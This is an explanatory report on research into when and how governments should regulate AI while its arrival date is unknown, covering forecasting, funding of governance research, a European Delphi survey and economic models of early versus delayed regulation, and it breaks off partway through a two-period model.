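# Research on When and How Governments Should Regulate AI Development While Its Timeline Is Unknown

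## Why the timing of AI regulation is a research question

Researchers who study the timing of AI regulation ask when rules on AI development should take effect, and what form they should take, while nobody knows how fast the technology will advance. The central unknown is when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Researchers call a person's estimate of that date an *AI timeline*, and careful forecasters give theirs as a spread of probabilities over years. Informed people's timelines range from the next few years to the second half of the century, and some people doubt that current methods will ever produce transformative AI.

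A legislature may have to decide this year whether to require safety testing of *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. If it acts now, it must base its definition of a dangerous system on today's systems. If that definition turns out wrong, the law will burden firms that pose little danger and miss the ones that are dangerous. If the legislature waits, AI may cause harm before a law is in place. Even without a disaster, within a few years companies can invest in one way of building the technology and users can arrange their work around it, making both hard to change.

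Some rules already exist. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act sets requirements for makers of general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The open questions for these governments are what to add, tighten or repeal, and when.

### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

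David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the standard version of the timing problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the argument around it, which is arguably more useful to a regulator.

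It explains what makes late control expensive. Collingridge's word was *entrenchment*: other technologies come to depend on the one in question, until changing it means changing them too. He also found that some technologies resist correction more than others. From cases such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle he drew a list of warning signs, among them long lead times, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. Frontier AI shows at least the last two. Large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND. The models themselves are a different matter, since a developer can alter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers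 in a day. (If it has released the trained model for anyone to download, it cannot call the copies back.)

Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions with a low *control cost*, his term for the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. He had decisions about technology in mind, but the same test applies to regulations, which may also prove mistaken.

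Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the dilemma rests on questionable assumptions about time, knowledge and power, including that whoever controls a technology stands outside the process that creates it. They also note that Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" mean. This vagueness matters for AI because 2026 is late for regulating chatbots, one of which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but may be early for regulating transformative AI.

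The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A government that waits to learn about those effects therefore relies on the same process that entrenches the technology.

Lawyers worry about a related *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes gridlocked legislatures, ossified regulation and slow courts, which leave some problems under increasingly outdated frameworks and others without meaningful oversight. The introduction to the volume containing that chapter, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), uses privacy law as an example. Drafters write rules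 for the information technology of their time, and the practices they meant to constrain soon fall outside the wording.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different remedies, though people sometimes treat them as one problem. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma, because it would not know what law to pass.

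### Deep uncertainty, and three separate unknowns

A car insurer cannot say which drivers will crash next year, but it knows the crash rate well enough to set a premium. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of risk from true uncertainty, in which nobody can measure the probabilities of the outcomes (*Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, 1921). Policy analysts now use a broader concept, *deep uncertainty*. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable the various outcomes are, and how much to value them. Methods that first predict the future and then choose the best response to it have little basis in such cases.

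AI regulation meets all three conditions. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over timelines to disputes about how AI will develop and spread. Experts differ on whether more data and more *compute*, the chips and processing power that train and run AI models, will carry current methods to human-level ability. They also differ on how fast the economy would absorb such systems and how fast the systems would keep improving. People also have different values, so a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

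When transformative AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and which rules would reduce the danger are separate questions, though public debate tends to treat them as one. One person can expect transformative AI by 2030 and think it mostly benign, while another expects it in 2060 and fears a catastrophe. Systems well short of general intelligence could also pose serious risks in cybersecurity or biology, so the danger may come before transformative AI does. Even people who agreed on both the date and the danger could disagree about which rules would help. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Whatever the timeline, a badly designed rule can favor large incumbents over startups or hamper defensive uses of AI.

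Forecasts mainly help governments estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Evidence about its dangers has to come largely from testing models, and evidence about which rules work from studying how regulation performs. If forecasts shorten, a government learns that it may have less time to act, but very little about what rules to write.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The RAND review mostly concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, so it could arrive years before or after AGI. The table gives the review's main central estimates.

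| Method | What people were forecasting | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Same survey, other wording | Full automation of labor | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) |
| Metaculus, a site that pools users' predictions | AGI, by the site's own criteria | About 2070 (2020) | About 2033 (early 2026) |
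| "Biological Anchors", a model that compares compute with the brain | AGI | About 2050 (2020) | About 2030 (with updated trends) |

At the extremes, some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years when the review appeared, while the more skeptical researchers, who think deep learning needs to be replaced, expected it in the 2050s or later.

Differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median for machines that outperform people at every task, although the two milestones sound similar. Framing the question differently shifts answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Prediction sites need criteria that someone can verify, and these are usually easier to meet, so their dates are probably early compared with the surveys. Definitions don't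 explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

It is much clearer that forecasts of AGI have moved earlier than when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review from a careers-advice nonprofit, looked at forecasts from five groups of experts and found that every group had shortened its estimates. It also judged none of the forecasts reliable enough to rule AGI soon in or out. A few well-known forecasters moved their dates later in late 2025, but these were still much earlier than the mid-century estimates common five years before. The size of the changes should worry legislators, because the median forecast among AI researchers moved by thirteen years between surveys one year apart, and many laws take more than a year to pass.

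Newer forecasts concern nearer and better-defined targets. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a Forecasting Research Institute survey that opened on April 20, 2026. The survey asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, with 80 percent success, on a benchmark from the evaluation group METR. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. Superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour and a half at that success rate, and all three groups expected this to reach three to four hours by the end of the year. METR updated the benchmark on May 8, while the survey was still open, to include a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

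### Why nobody can check them

AGI would arrive only once, and nobody can score a forecast of its arrival before then. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the forecast, although that finding rests on a small dataset.

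Forecasters who do well on short-range questions may not do well on long-range ones. In one long forecasting tournament, superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a more direct test, in which people who expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier predicted the year's progress about as well as the others did. One reason is that forecasters can expect benchmark scores to climb quickly and still hold long timelines, because they think benchmarks reveal little about the abilities that matter. Another year of accurate predictions about test scores would not settle that disagreement.

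Quantitative models are no more reliable. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs shift the forecast by decades. Nobody has systematically replicated the main models. Forecasts also influence the progress they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent. Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge saw the same loop in energy planning and called it the "hedging circle." Planners built capacity for the high demand they had forecast, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and demand rose as predicted.

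RAND's reviewers rate the growth of compute, the scale of investment and the shift toward earlier dates as robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones. That seems about right, with a reservation over the shift. They lean on the agreement between independent methods, yet they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce shared errors. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, under researchers who checked the citations, and it does not claim to be systematic.)

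### When questions and how questions

If no single date is reliable enough to base a law on, researchers have to divide the timing problem into smaller questions they can study. "When" questions cover a rule's start date, the order in which its steps take effect, and any *trigger* (an observable condition, set in advance, that brings the rule into force or requires its review). "How" questions cover which developers the rule binds, what it requires of them, and who enforces it.

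The right time to regulate can differ from one AI policy to another. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. The gaps between these stages can last decades, as when American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, but they can also be short because software spreads quickly. A model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so a rule on testing for that ability has to take effect before release. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, provided the government has already set up the systems to deliver it.

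The two kinds of question also constrain each other. A legislature might apply a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which officials can observe fairly easily. But compute does not determine what a model can do, and developers can use just under the set amount, so the threshold may need revision as methods improve. Beliefs about timing also affect how rules are designed. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

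## What the research consists of and who does it

Small nonprofit institutes do much of this research, alongside universities and larger think tanks such as RAND. One of these institutes, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), started ten years ago. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people during 2025, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, grew from 20 to 28 staff that year and produced more than 30 publications, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

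Both institutes also work directly with governments. LawAI's staff draft model laws and regulations for US state and federal legislatures, review other people's bills, and brief legislative staff on legal questions. Its director advised the EU's AI Office on the safety chapter of a voluntary code that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. Governments also commission expert panels, as California did on frontier AI. Britain's science ministry publishes the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of researchers. Sarma and colleagues note that AI advanced too fast for the report's annual schedule. The first edition appeared in January 2025, two updates followed that autumn, and the second edition came out in February 2026.

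Fellowships take up much of the remaining effort. In 2025, 74 people went through GovAI's three-month program, and former participants took jobs at the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships, up from 638 the year before. Placing specialists in public agencies matters because the agencies are small. LawAI puts the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the federal government, at roughly $10 million. LawAI also helped write a plan for bringing technical experts into government quickly during an AI-related security crisis.

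### Who pays for it

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

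Those totals do not show how much goes to governance research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical safety research at $157 million in 2025, so governance can account for only part of the other $194 million. Individual grants vary widely in size. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient's money, lists $441,613 for GovAI's research and training in *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025). Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years.

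Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited work in six areas: technical tools for governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis, which includes timelines. A first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The initial form took about an hour, and applicants could expect an answer within three weeks. Projects had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, so a study of bias in hiring software would not normally qualify.

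Coefficient closed the call in January 2026 to free staff for finding gaps in the field and recruiting people to fill them. A staff member explained the decision in a 2026 post, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which estimates that each new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. One commenter, who sometimes makes grants for another fund, was unconvinced and said he could immediately name five organizations able to put another $10 million to good use. The staff member replied that designing a new project and finding someone to lead it takes far more time than answering applications. Both can be right, but academics with good questions about the timing of AI rules lost an obvious place to apply in a year when funding roughly tripled.

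Coefficient also has to choose what to fund without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. Most of its AI teams cover one subject each and spread their grants over a range of possible dates, while one newer team plans only for arrival within the next few years. Caleb Watney, who co-founded the think tank Institute for Progress, took over Coefficient's US AI policy work in July 2026, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who previously ran that work, kept governance and international policy.

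Other funders are growing quickly. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of public information, estimates that giving will rise from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026 at Longview Philanthropy, and from nothing to $250 million at the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. These are rough figures for AI safety as a whole, and they count some money twice because funders give through one another. Even so, Coefficient accounted for more than 70 percent of the 2025 giving listed, so its view of the risks has a lot of influence over which timing questions researchers study. Funders with other concerns have far less to spend. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* shows €3.5 million in grants across 27 countries, for work that includes lawsuits and exposing the market power of large technology companies.

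### What the studies ask

LawAI's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, sorts the field's work into three kinds. Problem-clarifying research covers how AI might develop and on what timeline, who will build it, and what stands in the way of governing it. Option-identifying research covers who could influence AI and by what means. Prescriptive research recommends particular policies and works out their details. A study of how fast training costs are rising belongs to the first kind, a study of which agency could inspect a data center to the second, and a draft inspection law to the third.

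The review found more organized work on describing the problem than on drafting proposals. Its author estimates that it covers at best 70 percent of the research on many of these questions, partly because much important work is unpublished. The imbalance may therefore be smaller than it looks. But Coefficient also complained, in its later call, that promising policies typically needed more development before policymakers could debate or implement them.

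Forecasting studies can help with that drafting when they address a narrower question than when AGI will arrive. GovAI researchers, for instance, forecast how many models would exceed various levels of training compute through 2028. A legislator choosing a threshold needs to know whether it will cover a handful of models in three years or several hundred, and the answer doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. Other researchers track *indicators*, measurements that could show whether AI is advancing faster than expected. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the length of tasks that AI agents can finish alone, scores on private tests, and how much AI helps with AI research. They want several imperfect measures because companies can train models to do well on any single one.

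Tests of dangerous capabilities measure what a model could help someone do, but a government cannot tell from a test score how much more likely an attack has become. In a December 2025 report for GovAI, Luca Righetti tries to estimate that increase for biological weapons, using historical cases, expert estimates and the rates of comparable events. He supposes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of people with science degrees to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. In his model, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

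A regulator can compare a figure like that with the cost of a safeguard. But the figure depends on the assumed 10 percent, and only experiments with real people and models can measure the actual value. In a separate GovAI project, experts and forecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk of epidemics. Models had already reached capability levels that the experts had not expected until after 2030.

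Legal researchers ask what governments can do without a new law. An agency that can already demand information from developers can start this year, while a legislature may take several years to grant new powers. LawAI's US team studies which powers regulators have to make rules, collect information and enforce compliance, and which they lack. This work can be very quick. In November 2025 the team's lawyers published an analysis of an executive order against state AI laws while it was still a leaked draft. They doubted the legal basis for the order's planned litigation task force and raised concerns about a provision for withholding federal grants. Earlier that year they had concluded that a proposed federal moratorium on state AI rules raised problems under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may put in a budget bill.

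Economists model the costs of regulating early and of regulating late, and decision analysts look for rules that would work tolerably well in many different futures.

### Four futures and about 400 questions

In scenario exercises, researchers suppose a particular future and ask what governments would need to know in it. Barnett and Scher (2025) used this method to build a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which lists about 400 questions under four scenarios. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that spent most of its history on technical AI safety and moved toward policy in 2023.

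| Scenario | What governments do | A question that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, then use them | Which compute would need monitoring once a halt began? |
| US National Project | The US races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | How could officials measure the US lead? |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to private companies, with little intervention | How much should governments be able to see inside those companies? |
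| Threat of Sabotage | Rival powers slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | How long would a country need to build its own chips or data centers? |

The questions about secrecy, for example, differ between a national project and Threat of Sabotage. In a national project, the US would want security strong enough to keep out every rival. Threat of Sabotage works only if security keeps terrorists from stealing the models while still letting rival governments see each other's progress and interfere with it. A study of how to protect AI models is useful in both cases, but a government would use the results differently.

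Some questions matter in every scenario, including how much compute frontier models will need and what they will be able to do. Others matter in only some. Barnett and Scher mark the question of how a US project might gain a decisive advantage as helpful in the two scenarios built on rivalry, but not for designing a halt. A funder who cannot tell which scenario will occur has good reason to fund research on the shared questions first.

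The agenda favors a halt over its other three scenarios. Barnett and Scher think that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction by default, focus mostly on a halt, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous." The risk ratings for each scenario are also their own. Someone who thinks AI will stay controllable could accept the four descriptions and rank the scenarios in the opposite order. The agenda could still be useful to that person, because its main recommendation is that governments build the ability to halt, which they could do now and might never use.

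The agenda's scenarios also differ much more in what governments do than in when AI arrives. Barnett and Scher expect AI smarter than the smartest humans soon, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s. Research meant to be useful if transformative AI arrives in 2060 would need further scenarios, such as one in which progress stalls and governments lose interest. Barnett and Scher also acknowledge that many of the 400 questions are "one or two steps removed from well-scoped research projects," so a funder could not assign them to researchers as written.

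### Asking experts: a European Delphi

Researchers can also ask a group of experts what they expect and want. In a *Delphi* study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, usually until their views converge. A *policy Delphi* uses similar rounds to collect the range of opinions and the reasons for them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on the future of European AI governance.

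The researchers tested their questions at a workshop in Brussels in October 2023 and then invited 203 people with expertise in AI policy. Twenty-two answered the first round, between April 16 and May 7, 2024: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other nonprofits, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. Nineteen answered the second round, between May 28 and June 18, and twelve of them had also answered the first. In all, 29 people took part, three of them from industry.

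In the first round, participants gave each of eight statements about the future two scores out of 5, one for how likely it seemed and one for how much they would welcome it. A score of 3 was neutral. The table gives the average scores.

| Statement | Likelihood | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Over the next ten years AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps | 4.18 | 1.67 |
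| The EU's AI Office will become a powerful enforcer within five years | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems will be central to the EU's success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
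| Safety concerns will lead to severe restrictions on larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation will drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 2.64 | 1.86 |

The panel agreed most strongly on the likelihood of the first statement. Forty-five percent called it likely and 36 percent very likely, which add up to the 81 percent that Ojanen and colleagues report. Nobody called it unlikely. The panel thought the outcomes it wanted most, global governance and citizen participation, would probably not happen.

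In the second round, participants rated what would keep the EU's AI rules up to date. Enforcement resources got the highest rating, 4.44 out of 5, followed by amending the rules through secondary legislation, at 3.94. A technology-neutral definition of AI and the risk-based approach each got 3.61, and standards written with industry got 3.56. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, got the lowest rating, 3.39, although the EU increasingly relies on them. Eighty percent of participants rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 58 percent wanted the EU to regulate chips and compute directly.

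The remaining answers were more mixed. Participants rated every stage of an AI system's life as a priority for regulation, from computing infrastructure (4.05) to adoption by society (3.79). They somewhat preferred updating existing laws for sectors such as health to writing new AI laws (3.58), and thought the Digital Services Act was the most useful companion to the AI Act (3.95). They doubted that international cooperation should focus mainly on frontier AI (2.68), and considered technical standards bodies a more important forum than the UN (3.63 against 2.79). On industrial policy, they favored public digital infrastructure (4.42) and stricter antitrust enforcement (4.32), and gave much less support to growing large European AI companies (2.79).

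The 81 percent comes from 18 of 22 people. If one of them had answered "neutral," the result would have fallen below the 80 percent that Ojanen and colleagues required for a high level of consensus. The participants also don't seem to have considered speed the EU's main problem. When they chose the three most important gaps in its approach to AI, only five included the pace of technology, while twelve included the concentration of power in large US companies.

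A consultation like this is good evidence of what a group of informed people believed in the spring of 2024. Participants answered separate questions about likelihood and desirability, which kept their hopes distinct from their forecasts. The consultation cannot establish that AI will outpace governments, because nobody defined "keeping up" precisely enough to test the prediction, and the participants had no special ability to predict events ten years ahead. It also cannot show how much a larger enforcement budget would achieve, which would require comparing well-funded and poorly funded regulators.

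Only 14 percent of those invited joined the panel, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry participants may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. They think the shortage is less likely to have skewed the finding about enforcement, since companies also want legal certainty. That is only partly convincing, because a company may want both clear rules and a weak enforcer. Unlike in a standard Delphi study, second-round participants did not see the first round's full results or revise their earlier answers, so the study does not show whether the experts would have changed their minds after hearing each other's arguments.

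### Using AI to do the research

The Delphi was published more than a year after the Brussels workshop, which is a long time in a field that changes every few months. AI can now speed up some of this work. In a randomized trial that GovAI describes, AI tools raised productivity by 34 to 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. Sarma and colleagues describe how they used language models to write RAND's review of AGI forecasts.

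The lead researcher supplied outlines and the main ideas. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 turned these into drafts between October and December 2025. The researchers then pointed out errors and unclear arguments, the models proposed revisions, and the researchers accepted them or asked for new ones. They repeated this process dozens of times. Sarma and colleagues say this allowed a small team to cover more literature in less time, though they had no comparison team to test this.

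The drafts contained wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist, so all four authors checked every reference in a final pass, partly with the help of language models. The drafts also sometimes overstated how confident a source was. This is a serious fault in a review of forecasts, because the uncertainty is much of what a policymaker needs to know. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and the authors expect AI systems to take over much of the back-and-forth.

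AI saved the most time on reading and drafting, which made up most of RAND's review because it collected no new data. AI saves less time in studies that need answers from people. Each round of the European Delphi stayed open for three weeks so that busy officials and academics could reply, and faster drafting would not have shortened that. Peer review also takes time, and RAND's was still under way in February 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI released new frontier models, which gave the authors more to add.

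## Weighing early rules against waiting for evidence

A government that waits for better research still has to decide what rules apply in the meantime. Economists compare acting early with acting late using *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. For example, a company unsure of future demand sometimes does better to delay building a factory, even one with a positive expected profit, because waiting lets it avoid paying for a factory nobody needs.

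Option value depends on how hard each choice is to undo. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. Permanent environmental damage is a reason to act sooner, while the sunk cost of a policy is a reason to act later. A power company that installs pollution scrubbers can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. AI policy has the same two problems. A developer can't recover sales lost while a product waits for approval, and it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

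### A two-period example

Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system causes harm worth 200 if nobody regulates it, and a safe one causes none. A strict rule prevents all the harm, but the compliance work and delayed products cost 10 in each of two periods. After the first period, everyone learns whether the system is dangerous. By then, a share *h* of the harm has already happened or can no longer be prevented.

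If the government were going to learn nothing, it should regulate, because the rule would cost 20 over the two periods and the expected harm without it is 40 (20 percent of 200). But the government will learn something, which gives it a reason to wait. Waiting brings an expected harm of 40*h* in the first period and a 20 percent chance of needing the rule in the second, which adds an expected cost of 2. The total expected cost of waiting is therefore 40*h* + 2.

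If the government can never repeal the rule, acting now costs 20, and waiting costs less when *h* is below 0.45. When *h* is 0.2, for instance, waiting costs 10, so the option to decide later is worth 10.

If the government can repeal the rule after the first period, acting now costs 10 plus a 20 percent chance of another 10, for an expected total of 12. Waiting then costs less only if *h* is below 0.25. A government that expects 30 percent of the harm to come early should therefore wait if the rule would be permanent but act now if it could repeal the rule, even though the danger is the same.

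Reversible rules therefore justify acting earlier and on weaker evidence. When repeal is possible, both courses lead to the same second period, in which the rule applies only if the system is dangerous. The government then has to compare costs in the first period alone, and acting now is worthwhile if:

chance of danger × share of the harm that comes early × size of the harm > cost of the rule for one period

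Halving the chance of danger to 10 percent doubles the threshold for *h* from 0.25 to 0.5, and so does doubling the cost of the rule. Two people who disagree about acting now must disagree about at least one of these four quantities, or about whether repeal would really happen. Most laws fall somewhere between permanent and easily repealed. If there is an even chance that the legislature would get around to repealing an unnecessary rule, acting now costs 16 and the threshold is 0.35. (All this leaves aside the political arguments for waiting.)

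The example's assumption that a late rule works as well as an early one favors waiting. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures do far more good before the disease has spread. The case for such measures can weaken with time even as the evidence improves. If a late rule prevented only half of the remaining harm, waiting would lead to a loss of at least 22, and acting now would lead to a smaller loss even if the rule were permanent.

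The example also assumes that everyone learns the truth after the first period, whatever the government does. If people can discover the danger only by using the system, a rule strict enough to stop its use also prevents them from discovering it. The government then knows no more in the second period than in the first and has to keep the rule. The right to repeal is worth nothing, so the cost of acting now returns to 20 and the threshold to 0.45. Economists who model AI regulation disagree mainly about this assumption.

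### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also lead to a disaster, meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors can't switch back.

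Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one numerical example, the estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years to arrive on average. The estimated chance that one is still to come falls to about 13 percent after ten years without a disaster and about 8 percent after twenty.

A planner acting for society as a whole would adopt the new technology in a sector once the extra output exceeds the expected loss. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

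N − O > p × a × s × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1) × N/(r − n)]

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, p is the current chance that a disaster is coming, a is the rate at which it would arrive, and s is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back. Their product is the yearly risk of being trapped. The brackets contain a trapped sector's losses. The sector gives up all future output from the old technology, which grows at rate g. It also suffers yearly damage of d times its new output, which grows at rate n. The planner discounts future gains and losses at rate r.

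Over time p falls and N rises further above O, so every sector eventually meets the condition, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest. Adoption should therefore be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. In the numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

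Surprisingly, faster progress calls for slower adoption. One reason is that a faster-growing technology does more damage by the time a disaster arrives. The other is that its future output grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of about 71 at 2.6 percent growth and 500 at 3.8 percent. Future benefits grow in the same way, but society can still collect most of them after a short delay, whereas a trapped sector can't escape its losses.

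The pattern does not hold in every sector. With the same numbers, the condition implies that the safest sector adopts after about 9 years at the higher growth rate instead of about 18 at the lower one, while the most dangerous sector adopts after about 59 years instead of about 43. Faster progress is therefore a reason to adopt later where a disaster would do the most damage and sooner where it would do little.

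The result also depends heavily on assuming that damage grows in proportion to capability. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant and find that faster growth then calls for faster adoption. The same happens in the main model in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output. They argue that proportional damage describes AI better, since a system that writes better can also produce more effective disinformation. This seems plausible, but better systems also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do, so the net damage may grow more slowly than capability.

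The calculation also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the 4 percent discount rate, and its growth rate of 3.8 percent is already close to that limit. As growth approaches 4 percent, the recommended level of adoption falls to zero. Transformative AI could well raise growth above 4 percent, where the model has no solution. In this model, slower adoption does not slow AI progress, because the technology improves at the same rate however many sectors use it, so a government considering a limit on training more capable systems would need a different model.

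Acemoglu and Lensman argue that firms adopt the technology earlier than the planner would because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, but regulators would need to know a lot about each one. A single rate would delay adoption everywhere without changing which sectors adopt first, and the most harmful uses may be the most attractive to firms. For example, a social media company may profit from AI content that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough, and they see a similar approach in the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

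### Learning from use

If the harms of AI become visible only when people use it, people learn much less from delay. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption *lab learning* and doubts that it fits many of the harms people worry about. Generative AI in schools, for instance, makes students' work harder to assess and may demotivate them, but over the longer term it offers new and personalized ways to learn. A laboratory study can measure the direct effects but not how teachers and students will adapt to them. Gans applies the same reasoning to the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes his view that a pause is justified if it lets people learn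 about the harms, and that otherwise only someone very worried should want one.

Gans's model has two periods. In each period, full use of AI brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, damage d. Because d is larger than b, a planner who knew AI was harmful would not use it. The planner starts with a probability p that AI is harmful and chooses how widely to use it in the first period. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of cases in which it is used, so using AI in 30 percent of cases gives a 30 percent chance of discovering the harm.

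Suppose that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. Full use then has an expected value of b − pd in the first period. It also reveals whether AI is harmful, so in the second period the planner keeps the benefit if AI is safe and withdraws it otherwise. With δ for the weight on the second period, full use is worthwhile if:

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b > 0, or p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

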